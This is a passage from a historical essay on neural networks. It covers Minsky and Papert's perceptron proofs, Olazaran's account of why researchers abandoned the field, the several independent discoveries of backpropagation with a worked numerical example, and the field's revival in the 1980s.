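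One extra unit between the inputs and the output, called a hidden unit, solves the problem. It receives both inputs with weights of 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only when both inputs are on. It connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. The output unit also receives each input directly, with a weight of 1, and has a threshold of 0.5.

| Inputs | Hidden unit | Sum at the output unit | Output |
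|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

All of this was known before 1969. *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks* (Liu, 2024) recounts that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proved in 1943 that networks of threshold units can compute any function of yes-or-no inputs. In a 1961 review article, the engineer J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of one layer and pointed out that these limits get worse as the number of inputs grows. A single unit can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions of two inputs, but only 1,882 of the 65,536 possible functions of four.

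Hawkins also wrote that nobody had found a general way to teach the intermediate layers, the problem that would stop researchers. A person had to choose the weights in the table by hand. When a network with a hidden layer gives a wrong answer, the perceptron rule doesn't show which hidden units caused the error or what they should have done instead.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and Rosenblatt had known each other since the Bronx High School of Science, and people enjoyed watching them argue at conferences around 1960. Minsky and Papert began their joint study in about 1963. Both have admitted that money was one reason. Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines" although the work seemed to be making no progress. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, concedes "some hostility" and says misleading attempts at practical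 applications were wasting funding and energy, but insists that most of the motive was intellectual.

The perceptrons in Minsky and Papert's book have a layer of fixed units in front of the adjustable weights, as the Mark I did. Such a perceptron can compute exclusive-or if one fixed unit receives both inputs, so IISc's claim that the Mark I could never have done so is wrong. Rosenblatt had proved that a perceptron with enough association units can represent any classification. Minsky and Papert therefore asked how much of the picture each fixed unit must be connected to. They called the largest number of cells connected to any one unit the perceptron's *order*. A perceptron of low order combines many small local observations, which was the attraction of the idea.

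Minsky and Papert proved that some simple questions require a perceptron of very high order. One is parity, whether the number of lit cells is odd or even, which for two cells is the same as exclusive-or. Suppose a perceptron of order *k* computes parity for a picture of *n* cells. Rearranging the cells doesn't change the answer, so averaging the weights over every rearrangement gives a perceptron that still works. Its sum depends only on *m*, the number of lit cells, and is a polynomial in *m* of degree at most *k*. To give the right answers, the sum has to cross the threshold *n* times, once between 0 and 1 lit cells, again between 1 and 2, and so on up to *n*. A polynomial of degree *k* can cross a given level at most *k* times, so *k* must be at least *n*, and some unit must receive every cell in the picture.

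Another is connectedness, whether a drawing is all in one piece. Suppose each fixed unit receives only cells from a small circle, and the drawing is so long that no circle reaches both ends. Some such drawings are in two pieces, become one piece if either end alone is changed, and remain in two pieces if both ends are changed. Let the perceptron's sum for the original be *s*, and let the changes to the left and right ends add *a* and *b*. The original is in two pieces, so *s* ≤ θ. Each single change joins it, so *s + a* > θ and *s + b* > θ, which means *a* and *b* are both positive. Then *s + a + b* > θ, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the drawing with both changes as one piece. Even without the limit on distance, computing connectedness is impractical. Minsky and Papert found that for a picture of 100 by 100 cells, some units would need to receive many hundreds of cells.

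An ordinary computer program can answer both questions with little memory. To test connectedness, it starts at one lit cell, marks all the lit neighbours it can reach, erases what it has marked and checks whether anything is left. Minsky and Papert emphasized this comparison.

These theorems are correct, and they cover machines with one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert proved nothing comparable about networks with more layers. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and said that confirming or rejecting that judgement was an important research problem. They were less careful in a 1971 report to funders on MIT's Project MAC, where they wrote that virtually nothing was known about what perceptrons with a hidden layer of threshold units could compute, but that they believed such a machine "can do little more than can a low order perceptron". If they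 meant networks of any size, McCulloch and Pitts had refuted this in 1943.

### Olazaran's account of how the argument ended

Sociologists of science say a controversy reaches closure when it ends and one interpretation is accepted as fact. Olazaran argues that closure against neural networks did not follow from the theorems, because they allowed several interpretations and researchers at the time held these different views.

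Rosenblatt's Cornell colleague David Block replied to *Perceptrons* in 1970. He pointed out that people cannot see parity or connectedness either. Nobody can tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, and readers could hardly tell which of the two tangled patterns on the book's cover was connected. A machine with the same weakness might therefore be a good start for someone trying to model human perception. Block also complained that Minsky and Papert had treated what perceptron researchers regarded as "a temporary handhold" as the final structure. Minsky and Papert had only their intuition about the networks that interested Rosenblatt most, which had several layers and feedback, and Block could offer little more than promises about them.

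So logic alone did not justify the step from "one layer is limited" to "neural networks are not worth pursuing". Olazaran thinks the other factor was symbolic AI. By the mid-1960s symbolic AI had laboratories, students, steady sponsorship from ARPA and a suitable programming language, LISP. In the late 1950s and early 1960s its centres at MIT, Carnegie and Stanford monopolised access to computers. Early neural network machines were partly analogue, storing weights as continuous quantities, and digital computers were displacing analogue ones at about the same time. Many people thought simulating a parallel network on a serial computer was a poor use of an expensive machine. Because researchers had a growing alternative, they could treat a theorem of limited scope as a verdict on neural networks in general without losing anything by it.

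Papert wrote in 1988 that readers took *Perceptrons* as proof that the neural network approach was dead, when he and Minsky had "really demonstrated something much less than this". He blamed AI researchers' habit of looking for one mechanism to explain all intelligence, which led them to treat a finding about particular tasks as a judgement of the whole method. Neural networks were fashionable again by then, so he had good reason to narrow his claim. Minsky had been less modest in an interview published in 1981, when he said that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before 1969 and "our book put a stop to those".

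Olazaran's account is weakened by a method that settles part of the question in advance. He follows the sociologists Harry Collins and Bruno Latour in holding that technical superiority cannot explain why one side won, because the controversy itself determines which side counts as superior. This is a useful guard against hindsight, but it kept him from concluding that people left neural networks chiefly because the networks didn't work, whatever his interviews showed. The interviews are still the best evidence available, and they contain a good deal of support for that conclusion.

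His case is strongest as a comparison. Symbolic AI also had serious unsolved problems, including the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill criticized in 1973, yet ARPA kept funding it through the 1960s. Technical failure alone cannot explain why funders were patient with symbolic AI but not with neural networks.

### What Rosenblatt had to spend

ARPA had far more money to give than the Office of Naval Research. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the naval office from the mid-1950s, told Olazaran that in the 1960s it had "$40 or 50 K" to offer where ARPA could give hundreds of thousands of dollars, or even millions. By the National Research Council's figures, Project MAC alone spent roughly $770,000 a year on AI, at least fifteen times the amount Denicoff described. Rosenblatt approached both ARPA and the National Science Foundation without success. Denicoff thought this was because Rosenblatt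 promised scientific understanding instead of applications. Rosenblatt had also taken some part in the peace movement during the Korean War and never obtained a security clearance, but the naval office supported him anyway.

Richard O'Brien, who headed biological sciences at Cornell, gave a different account at a tribute after Rosenblatt's death in 1971. He said that only a few years earlier Rosenblatt had been receiving hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in grants. He blamed the Mansfield amendment of 1969, Congress's restriction on military research, for making the money melt "like summer snow". His figure may include Rosenblatt's other projects, which by then included memory experiments on rats and a search for planets around other stars. If O'Brien was right, Rosenblatt had much more money in the later 1960s than Denicoff implies, and lost it later and more suddenly. But Denicoff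 was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before *Perceptrons* appeared.

Neither naval official Olazaran interviewed believed that money would have saved the project. Denicoff called that "too easy an answer" and said that a new programme usually makes most of its progress within a few years. Marshall Yovits, who had approved Rosenblatt's early grants, thought a large machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the day. Funders have an interest in believing that what they declined to fund would have failed, but these two had backed Rosenblatt when others ridiculed him.

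### Why the three main groups stopped

Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford built networks called Madalines. In 1959, Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff had invented the least mean squares (LMS) algorithm, a learning rule that adjusts weights to reduce the average squared error. The rule worked for one layer, and in 1962 Widrow described a trial-and-error procedure for two. The machine first changed as few hidden units as possible to correct the answer, and altered the second layer only if no such change worked. This succeeded on a network with three hidden units and one output, but Widrow could not turn it into a general method. "We tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded", he told Olazaran, and he gave that failure as his reason for leaving the field.

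Widrow had good work to move on to. He used the LMS algorithm to make radio antennas that learned to filter out jamming, and engineers at Bell Laboratories used it to clean up signals on telephone lines and cancel echoes. By the late 1980s even the cheapest modems used it. When *Perceptrons* appeared, he thought its mathematics was good but its conclusions were "pretty much irrelevant" to the more complicated networks he had worked on.

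At the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), Charles Rosen led a group that built a learning machine called Minos. His colleague Nils Nilsson wrote in a 1965 book that no efficient way of training layered machines was known. Nilsson worked on the problem himself but made little progress. Meanwhile, funding was running out, and members of the group admired new programs from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory that turned photographs of blocks into line drawings and matched them with stored descriptions. In about 1966 the group hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach them LISP. Rosen then spent one and a half to two years persuading ARPA to fund a mobile robot, against resistance from people who distrusted anyone with a background in perceptrons. The result was Shakey, one of the best-known projects of symbolic AI.

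Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons. In 1962 he had published a list of fifteen open problems, including how to train the earlier connections in a perceptron with more than one layer, and how to separate a figure from its background. He considered the second of these, which is close to Minsky and Papert's problem of connectedness, one of the two most baffling. In his last years he worked on Tobermory, a perceptron that filled a large room and was supposed to see, hear and speak. He drowned in a boating accident in July 1971, on his 43rd birthday.

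These histories are the best argument against blaming Minsky and Papert's book. Three groups with different machines got stuck on the same problem, and two of them had moved on by the time the book was published. Some of the dates are unreliable because they come from memories more than twenty years old. Widrow recalled that Hoff left Stanford for Intel in 1965 or 1966, but Intel was not founded until 1968. Printed sources do confirm the order of events, however. Nilsson's admission dates from 1965, and Widrow's group published its work on antennas in 1967.

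Olazaran replies that Minsky's objections circulated for years before the book. Minsky had argued them in public before printing several of them in 1961, and he had visited SRI as a consultant. Rosen remembered that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". This is a fair point about influence, but when Olazaran asked Widrow, Rosen and Nilsson why they had stopped, none of them said that a theorem had changed his mind. They talked about training more than one layer, about money and about more promising work elsewhere.

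The two explanations are more compatible than their supporters suggest. Researchers were willing to leave neural networks because their work had stalled, and the SRI group moved to symbolic AI because it had money and prestige. *Perceptrons* mattered later, mainly to students and funders who had never built a perceptron, because it gave them an authoritative reason not to start.

### Did ten years pass without a significant paper?

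Minsky said in the 1981 interview that he and Papert had solved all the easy problems and left nothing for students to do. "As a result," he said, "ten years went without another significant paper on the subject." He may have been right about the mathematics of single-layer perceptrons, but he was wrong about neural networks as a whole, on which researchers in at least six countries published significant papers during that decade.

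- **Associative memory.** David Willshaw and two colleagues at Edinburgh described a network in 1969 that stored patterns across many connections at once. Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and James Anderson in the United States separately published related models in 1972. Such a network can recall a whole pattern from a damaged or partial copy.
- **Self-organisation.** In 1973 Christoph von der Malsburg, working in Germany, showed how units could come to respond to different features of a picture without a teacher. He and Willshaw then modelled how nerve fibres might form orderly maps in the brain, and Kohonen developed a widely used learning algorithm from the idea in the early 1980s.
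- **Learning without a teacher in the United States.** Stephen Grossberg published a series of papers on it in 1976. He had been a professor at MIT from 1967 to 1975 and later accused Minsky and Papert of "intellectual indifference and political hostility" to his discoveries.
- **Japan.** Shun-ichi Amari analysed networks that learn to store patterns and sequences in 1972. Kunihiko Fukushima published the cognitron, a multilayered network that organised itself, in 1975. His neocognitron of 1980 recognised characters even when they were shifted or distorted, and its layout anticipated the networks that later took over image recognition.

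The work hardest to reconcile with Minsky's remark is that of Alexey Ivakhnenko in Soviet Kyiv. From the mid-1960s, Ivakhnenko trained networks with many layers by building them one layer at a time. Each unit took two inputs and used ordinary regression to fit a simple quadratic formula to the desired output. Ivakhnenko then tested the units on data they had not been fitted to, kept the best, and used their outputs as inputs for the next layer. He stopped when another layer no longer helped. Since every unit was fitted directly to the final output, he did not need to work out which hidden unit had caused an error. In 1971, two years after Minsky and Papert had called the extension to many layers sterile, he described an eight-layer network in English in an American engineering journal.

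Ivakhnenko's method differed from backpropagation, which adjusts all the layers together by working backwards from the error and made multilayer networks popular in the 1980s. His networks handled small prediction and control problems, not photographs or speech. But they show that networks with many layers could learn, and that a researcher outside the American debate could find a way to train them.

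Some neural network research continued in the 1970s, but the research community had disappeared. Olazaran writes that those who continued worked as individuals, far from the main centres of AI and closer to psychology and neuroscience. Anderson recalled that many were doing similar things without communicating with each other. Minsky and Papert estimated in their book that perhaps a hundred groups had once experimented with perceptrons. Olazaran names twelve people for the 1970s and says his list is incomplete. Comparing groups with individuals is rough, but a fall of about nine-tenths is plausible.

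The decline was also mostly American. Olazaran found that Europe's share of the work grew, and even Lighthill had approved of computer studies of the brain. Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union therefore offer a partial test of how much the American abandonment set the field back. If Minsky's verdict and ARPA's preferences were all that held neural networks back, researchers less exposed to either should have made much more progress than the Americans. They produced several of the ideas that later mattered, but no network that performed a useful task much better than rival methods. The test is weak because these researchers were few and many of them wanted to explain the brain rather than build products.

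### What the abandonment cost

The chapter *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, from a set of university course notes, lists the false conclusions that people drew from the theorems and says the mistake lost the field "over a decade of progress". The mistake alone does not establish that loss, which also depends on what researchers would have achieved if they had stayed. Even if they left largely because of rivalry, money and fashion, the field may have lost little if they would have made no real progress in those ten years.

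There is some evidence that neural network research would have stalled even without the critique. Widrow and the SRI group tried to train multilayer networks while they still had funding and enthusiasm, and failed. Rosenblatt worked for nine years after listing the problem and did not solve it either, though he had less money and many distractions. On the other hand, a larger and more hopeful American community would surely have been more likely to notice Ivakhnenko's paper and build on it. The revival came in 1986, seventeen years after *Perceptrons*, and it is hard to believe that ten times as many people would have needed that long to find a better training method.

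The knowledge did not disappear either. Widrow's algorithm remained in use in the telephone network, where it was useful regardless of what anyone thought of neural networks, and Widrow became a leading figure in the field again in the late 1980s. Researchers also continued to publish a small literature on associative memory and self-organising networks. The abandonment therefore never came close to causing the loss of skills that would have turned a delay into a derailment.

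The abandonment of neural networks probably delayed ideas about them by several years, perhaps by more than ten. Whether it delayed anything useful depends on what a well-trained network could have done with the computers and data available in 1975.

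## Backpropagation and the revival of the 1980s

Researchers in the 1960s could not train a network's hidden units because they could not tell how much each one had contributed to an error. Backpropagation calculates this layer by layer, working backwards from the output. At least six people or groups arrived at the method, or at its mathematics, between the late 1950s and 1985, so it seems somebody was bound to find it. But neural network researchers took almost no notice of the earliest versions, and the field revived only when a group that was already trying to revive it rediscovered the method.

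### One pass forward and one back

Backpropagation needs units whose output changes smoothly. Instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at a threshold, such a unit puts its weighted sum *s* through an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

*output = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))*

A sum of 0 gives 0.5, a large positive sum gives nearly 1, and a large negative sum gives nearly 0. The slope of the curve equals output × (1 − output), so the curve is steepest in the middle and almost flat at both ends.

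The example network has two inputs, two hidden units called A and B, and one output unit. It has no thresholds, which keeps the sums short, and all its weights are invented. The task is exclusive-or and both inputs are on, so the right answer is 0.

In the forward pass, A weights both inputs by 0.5, so its sum is 1 and its output is 0.731. B weights them by −0.5 and 0.5, so its sum is 0 and its output is 0.5. The output unit weights A's output by 2 and B's by −1. Its sum is 2 × 0.731 − 0.5 = 0.962, so its output is 0.724, which is much too high.

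*Backward pass.* The gap between the right answer and the actual one is 0 − 0.724. Multiplying it by the slope at the output unit, 0.2, gives an error signal of −0.145. The minus sign means that the sum should have been lower. The error signal for each hidden unit is this number times the weight of its connection to the output, times its own slope:

- for A, −0.145 × 2 × 0.197 = −0.057
- for B, −0.145 × (−1) × 0.25 = +0.036

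So A should have been less active and B more active, because B holds the output down.

In the correction step, each weight changes by the error signal of the unit it leads to, times the value its connection carried, times a learning rate, which is 1 here.

| Connection | Old weight | Change | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each input to A | 0.5 | −0.057 | 0.443 |
| First input to B | −0.5 | +0.036 | −0.464 |
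| Second input to B | 0.5 | +0.036 | 0.536 |
| A to output | 2 | −0.106 | 1.894 |
| B to output | −1 | −0.072 | −1.072 |

With the new weights, the same inputs give 0.687 instead of 0.724. Training repeats this thousands of times over all the examples.

Backpropagation does not work with on-off units because it multiplies error signals by the slope of each unit's output. As an on-off unit's sum changes, its output stays the same except for a jump at the threshold, so its slope is 0 almost everywhere and the error signals are lost. Widrow's units at Stanford had sharp thresholds of this kind. In an interview quoted in Liu's history of backpropagation, Widrow says his group "would have given our eye teeth" for such a method, but that nobody then knew about smooth units. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who built the first well-known application of backpropagation, told Olazaran that the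 curves of on-off and smooth units look very similar but that mathematically the difference is "like night to day".

The backward pass is also efficient, finding the effect of every weight with about as much computation as one run of the network. The alternative is to nudge one weight at a time and rerun the network to see what changed. In Sejnowski's network, that would take 18,629 extra runs for every correction, one for each weight. By Werbos's account, Minsky had once tried nudging on a machine he never published, and its failure helped discourage him from this whole line of work.

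### A method with several inventors

| Who | When | What they wanted it for | What neural network researchers did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control theorists, including Pontryagin, Bryson and Ho | Late 1950s to 1969 | Steering a vehicle or missile at the lowest cost | Nothing until the 1980s |
| Seppo Linnainmaa | 1970 | Tracking rounding errors through long computer calculations | Hardly anyone cited his thesis before the 2010s |
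| Paul Werbos | About 1971, thesis in 1974 | A mathematical model of intelligence, then political forecasting | Very little until the 1980s |
| David Parker, Yann LeCun | 1985 | Training multilayer networks | They gave most of the credit to the next group |
| David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams | Worked out in 1982, published in 1986 | Training multilayer networks | Thousands adopted it |

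The control theorists found the method first because their problem has the same structure. Suppose an engineer wants to choose how hard to press a car's accelerator at each moment to minimize the cost of the whole trip. Pressing harder early on affects the rest of the trip, so the engineer starts from the cost at the end and works backwards, calculating how much the car's state at each moment contributed to it. Backpropagation does the same with layers in place of moments. LeCun wrote in 1988 that one could credit Pontryagin with the algorithm, but he also defended the importance of the 1986 work: "The concepts are new, if not the algorithm."

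Linnainmaa's work was a master's thesis in Finnish and had nothing to do with neural networks. Liu says Linnainmaa has "priority but no paternity", because the method used today does not derive from his.

Rumelhart, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, had read *Perceptrons* and was looking for a way to extend Widrow and Hoff's learning rule to more than one layer. He pretended that the units were linear, meaning that each unit's output was the sum of its weighted inputs, worked out the corrections on that basis, and then put the sigmoids in. He recognised only afterwards that the result was gradient descent, in which each step changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

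Rumelhart's colleagues were unimpressed. Hinton objected that hidden units that start alike would receive identical corrections and stay alike, though random starting weights prevent this. He also expected the method to get stuck in a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves even though a much better one exists elsewhere. He preferred the Boltzmann machine, a network of randomly switching units that he and Sejnowski were developing from an analogy with statistical physics. In 1983 Rumelhart took slides for two talks to a meeting and chose not to give the one on backpropagation.

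The people who made backpropagation famous had first set it aside for about two years. Hinton returned to it after spending more than a year failing to make Boltzmann machines work well enough. By his account, none of the ten students in his group would write the program because they were all sure that real neurons send only ones and zeros, so he wrote it himself in a weekend. He nearly gave up again when the trained weights did not look as he expected, but then noticed that the error was zero.

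### Why nobody listened to Werbos

Werbos had backpropagation some fifteen years before it became famous. As a doctoral student at Harvard, he was trying to express Freud's ideas mathematically. Freud had described an emotional charge that flows back from an object to whatever a person associates with it, and Werbos saw that a similar backward flow could train a multilayer perceptron. His committee was sceptical and told him to find a patron. Stephen Grossberg told him that the work was either already done or wrong. He approached Minsky in 1970 or 1971, and Minsky also turned him down. Werbos recalls explaining that smooth units offered a way round the conclusions of *Perceptrons*, and Minsky answering that everybody knew a neuron was a one-or-zero device.

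Werbos then wrote out the method as plainly as he could. The committee now agreed that it would work but thought it too slight for a Harvard doctorate. He graduated in 1974 by applying it to a forecasting problem about nationalism, at the suggestion of the political scientist Karl Deutsch. Werbos says one of the early doubters was Yu-Chi Ho, whose work with Bryson on control contained a similar algorithm.

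These memories come from someone who felt cheated of credit, but Minsky confirmed part of the story. When Olazaran asked him about funding in the early 1960s, Minsky brought up the episode himself, though he needed help with the name. He still thought the method was "not a good discovery", because it learned slowly and could not learn anything difficult.

Werbos had more bad luck after Harvard. In 1975 he lent his thesis to a pattern recognition researcher, who lost track of it under other papers. A 1978 journal article mentioned the method but left out the appendix explaining it because of page limits. In 1981 he asked Charles Smith, then at MIT, to fund a neural network project. As Werbos tells it, Smith replied that the idea was workable but that a civil servant was the wrong person to carry it out. Smith then moved to the System Development Foundation in California and helped fund Rumelhart's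 group.

Werbos suspects that his idea reached the group by word of mouth. Rumelhart flatly denied this and said he had never heard of Werbos until well after publishing. Olazaran leaves the matter open. Liu gives Werbos "priority and paternity" because neural network researchers picked up the method after he published it in 1982. That is hard to reconcile with Liu's own account, in which Rumelhart reinvented the method in the same year without knowing of Werbos, so priority seems a safer claim than paternity.

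### Does repeated discovery show that an idea was inevitable?

Sociologists have long argued that it does. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions made independently by several people at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor. Robert Merton went further in 1961, proposing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" and that the ones made only once need explaining, in a passage quoted by the University of Turku blog *Classics in Historiography of Science*. One of his examples is Henry Cavendish, who left many of his findings unpublished. Others made the same discoveries without knowing of his work.

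Applied to backpropagation, the argument runs as follows:

1. Several people found the method without help from one another.
2. It therefore did not depend on any one of them.
3. What they had in common was the state of knowledge at the time, so that must have been enough to make the discovery likely.
4. If any of them had failed, someone else would have found it, and not much later.

The second step is very well supported in this case. LeCun in France and Parker in the United States both published on backpropagation in 1985, and would still have been there without Rumelhart's group. The argument's weaknesses are in its last two steps.

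The people who discovered backpropagation in the 1980s shared much more than the general state of knowledge. Rumelhart had studied *Perceptrons*, which named the training of multilayer networks as an important research problem. Olazaran argues that this helped Minsky and Papert's opponents, because anyone who wanted to reopen the question knew where to start. Interest in neural networks was also rising before any of the three groups published. Three discoveries by people working on the same well-known problem are good evidence that the method was within reach of a reviving field, but they provide little evidence about whether the field had to revive. Linnainmaa and the control theorists are better evidence because they were working on different problems and had no stake in neural networks, but they found only the mathematics and did not use it to train a network.

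Researchers also kept rediscovering backpropagation partly because earlier versions were neglected. If neural network researchers had taken up Werbos's version in 1974, Rumelhart would have had no reason to look for one. Backpropagation seems to have been fairly easy to discover but surprisingly hard to get anyone to use, and the argument from multiple discovery applies only to its discovery.

Lists of examples have a further fault, which (Roughly) Daily points out while discussing Ogburn and Thomas's cases and the 261 that Merton collected. So many examples show that independent discovery is not particularly rare, but they don't show how often it happens. Measuring that would also require counting the discoveries that had only one discoverer, and nobody can count the ideas that were never discovered.

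Merton regarded single discoveries as forestalled multiples, which others would have made if the first discoverer had not, as the historian John Hedley Brooke explains in the London Review of Books. His evidence was that scientists worry so much about priority. This is good evidence that they expect competition, but treating single discoveries this way makes the argument very hard to refute, because a discovery made twice supports it and a discovery made once does not count against it. The idea of multiple discovery was itself discovered more than once. Merton (1963) noted that anthropologists, lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all pointed it out over the previous century and a half.

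A better reason to think the problem would have been solved is that there were two other, quite different ways to train a network with many layers. One was the Boltzmann machine, which could also train hidden units. Hinton, Sejnowski and David Ackley published it in 1985, before backpropagation became known, and Sejnowski found it about ten times slower than backpropagation. The other was Ivakhnenko's layer-by-layer method from Kyiv. If nobody had thought of backpropagation, people would probably still have trained multilayer networks, though more slowly and perhaps with less success.

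### Why the first generation missed it

Even so, the delay is odd, because the pieces of backpropagation all appeared in the same country within a few years of one another. Widrow and Hoff were using gradient descent on a single layer by 1960. Rosenblatt coined the phrase "back-propagating error-correction procedure" in his 1962 book, where he passed error signals back to the hidden units using rules of thumb that had no proper mathematical basis. The same book contains a section on perceptrons with smooth outputs.

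Liu admits to being still puzzled by this and offers six guesses, from most to least likely:

1. The researchers had bad luck.
2. The biology of the time misled them, since everyone "knew" that neurons either fire or do not.
3. They thought of learning as a way to build yes-or-no logical functions, so they kept on-off units.
4. They distrusted gradient descent because it might get stuck in local minima.
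5. They wanted to match digital computers, which work in discrete steps.
6. They wanted to keep their distance from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which included control theory.

If researchers in the 1960s missed backpropagation by bad luck, somebody might easily have found it in a rerun of the decade, and the date of its discovery depended heavily on chance. If they missed it because they shared a mistaken belief about neurons, most reruns would have gone the same way until that belief weakened.

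Bad luck is a more plausible explanation if few people were trying. Suppose each group had a 5% chance of finding the method during the 1960s. If only the three main American groups were trying, the chance that all of them would miss it is 86%, and bad luck is explanation enough. With the hundred groups that Minsky and Papert thought had experimented with perceptrons, the chance is less than 1%. Most of those hundred probably never attempted multilayer training, so the real chance is somewhere in between. But Liu's own evidence favours the hundred-group estimate more than his ranking suggests. Minsky gave the argument about neurons to Werbos in the early 1970s, and Hinton's students were still giving it more than ten years later. A mistake that so many people made separately is unlikely to be just bad luck.

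### How the field returned

The revival began before its researchers had backpropagation. In 1979 Hinton and James Anderson organised a small meeting in La Jolla, California, to bring the field's scattered researchers together. Rumelhart and others formed the Parallel Distributed Processing (PDP) group at San Diego in 1981. Some members had stayed with neural networks through the 1970s. Others, such as Rumelhart and Donald Norman, came from the symbolic side and were dissatisfied with how symbolic programs handled memory, errors and common sense. The computer scientist Jerome Feldman remembered yearly meetings in the early 1980s as "a small kind of revolutionary cell".

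Physicists then began to enter the field. John Hopfield, a respected physicist at the California Institute of Technology, published a network in 1982 that behaved like a magnetic material settling into a state of low energy. By one estimate that Olazaran quotes, Hopfield or his early converts had personally brought in about a third of the people in the field by the beginning of 1986. Hopfield was unsure whether they came because of his reputation or because they could now do some mathematics.

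The PDP group's early money came from the Office of Naval Research, which had also supported Rosenblatt, and from the System Development Foundation. Thomas McKenna of the naval office later recalled that it had funded the group when "nobody was sure that what they were doing would amount to anything". Olazaran gives no figures for either funder. Refusing to fund the group could have done the most damage at this point, although LeCun and Parker reached backpropagation without belonging to it.

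The PDP group published its work in two volumes in 1986, with backpropagation as a late addition. In one demonstration, a network with a single hidden unit learned exclusive-or after seeing each of the four possible inputs 558 times. A person had once had to choose the hidden unit's weights for this problem by hand.

Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg's NETtalk made a stronger impression. It learned to pronounce written English from examples, reading one letter at a time with three letters of context on either side. After training on 1,024 words, it was 95% accurate on those words and 78% accurate on further text from the same speaker. DECtalk, a commercial program with hand-written rules, was still better, but it had taken about fifteen years to develop, while Sejnowski and Rosenberg had built NETtalk in a summer, though DECtalk's designer replied that the part that turned letters into sounds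 had taken only three years.

After that the field grew very quickly. A meeting on neural networks in Santa Barbara had 60 participants in 1985, and its successor in Utah had 160 the next year. Widrow went to the Utah meeting after two decades away. Nobody recognised him until a speaker mentioned his 1963 work and he put up his hand. In June 1987 about 1,500 people attended the first International Conference on Neural Networks in San Diego, where 25 companies showed products.

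DARPA joined the revival late, beginning a study of neural networks in October 1987 with Widrow as director. The study led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years. According to a trade newspaper, Widrow had wanted to ask for five times as much. Jasper Lupo, the DARPA manager who sponsored the study, called the technology "more important than the atom bomb". DARPA approved $33 million over 28 months, or about $14 million a year instead of the proposed $49 million. One purpose of the programme was to compare neural networks with older methods. The agency's deputy director for research described the programme as a gamble, because no theory showed that large networks would do well on large problems.

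This sequence weakens the claim that funders alone decide what succeeds. The largest funder of AI contributed only after the breakthrough, and gave less than a tenth of the proposed total. Olazaran likewise insists that the field's growth was a result of its success, not a cause of it. Yet the PDP group had needed long-term funding earlier, and was fortunate that two smaller funders took the risk.

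### The same revival as evidence for both readings

Olazaran treats the return of neural networks as a rare natural experiment. Sociologists of science often say that a controversy could have ended differently, and this one later did. In a 1996 article, he writes that the revival "further demonstrated" that the evidence had always been open to more than one interpretation. He also points out that Minsky and Papert renewed their criticism in 1988, complaining, for example, that a small network had needed 45,200 trials to learn parity for four inputs and that nobody had shown such methods would work on larger problems. This made little difference, although their arguments had helped to close the debate in 1969.

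The same history can also support the delay reading. Neural networks lost their funding, their reputation and most of their researchers, but they still came back. If a good idea can survive those losses, then the verdict of 1969 only delayed neural networks.

Both arguments go further than the evidence. By 1988, neural network researchers had a working method for training hidden units, which they had lacked in 1969, so the field's change of mind does not show that its earlier judgment was arbitrary. Olazaran needs evidence that the field could have reached a different judgment with what people knew in 1969. A single revival is also not enough to support the delay reading, because it does not show that neural networks were bound to come back.

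The two claims are also compatible. It is possible both that researchers could have judged neural networks differently in 1969, as Olazaran argues, and that the networks would have succeeded eventually whatever the verdict, as the delay reading holds. The disagreement is over whether a different verdict would have had a lasting effect. Kevin Kelly, who is sympathetic to the idea that technology follows an inevitable course, concedes in *Progression of the Inevitable* that convincing proof would require running history more than once. That is impossible, but less conclusive evidence would still help.

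The funders' records would show how close the revival came to failing. It was fragile if the naval office and the System Development Foundation nearly turned the PDP group down and LeCun and Parker depended on the interest the group had created, but not if LeCun and Parker would have carried on without that interest.

If the AI winters only delayed AI, researchers outside the United States should have discovered backpropagation and used it. The evidence so far is mixed. Rumelhart accepted that Shun-ichi Amari in Japan had probably discovered it in the late 1960s, but added that Amari "didn't do anything with it".

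Historians could also count how many of the AI methods that researchers had abandoned by 1970 later returned. If most of them returned once conditions improved, that would strongly support the view that the winters delayed AI rather than derailed it. If neural networks were one of only a few that did, their return would look more like luck or a special merit of the method.

The most direct test would be to run backpropagation on a simulated computer of 1970. Papert told Olazaran that anybody could have done the PDP group's experiments without much funding "even in the 1960s", while Minsky thought the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive. Papert must be right about the smallest experiments. A network with only a handful of weights learned exclusive-or in 2,232 presentations. At a few hundred arithmetic steps each, that is under a million steps, which a large computer of the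 1960s could have done in minutes. But learning exclusive-or would not have kept a funder interested for long. A different verdict in 1969 might have changed the history of AI if backpropagation could also have done something useful on the machines of 1970. Otherwise, discovering it earlier might only have brought disappointment sooner.

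## Whether computing power and data were the limit

A large computer of 1970 could have trained a network to read handwritten digits, but not one to recognise everyday objects in photographs. Shortages of compute and data therefore explain most of the wait for the 2012 result that made neural networks famous, but not why several smaller results arrived only around 1990.

Rosenblatt knew early on that large networks would need more computing power than he had. *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2021) quotes his 1958 complaint that, as connections multiply, "the burden on a conventional digital computer soon becomes excessive". It estimates that computers became roughly ten million times faster before researchers returned to networks with many layers in the late 2000s.

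### Hinton's list

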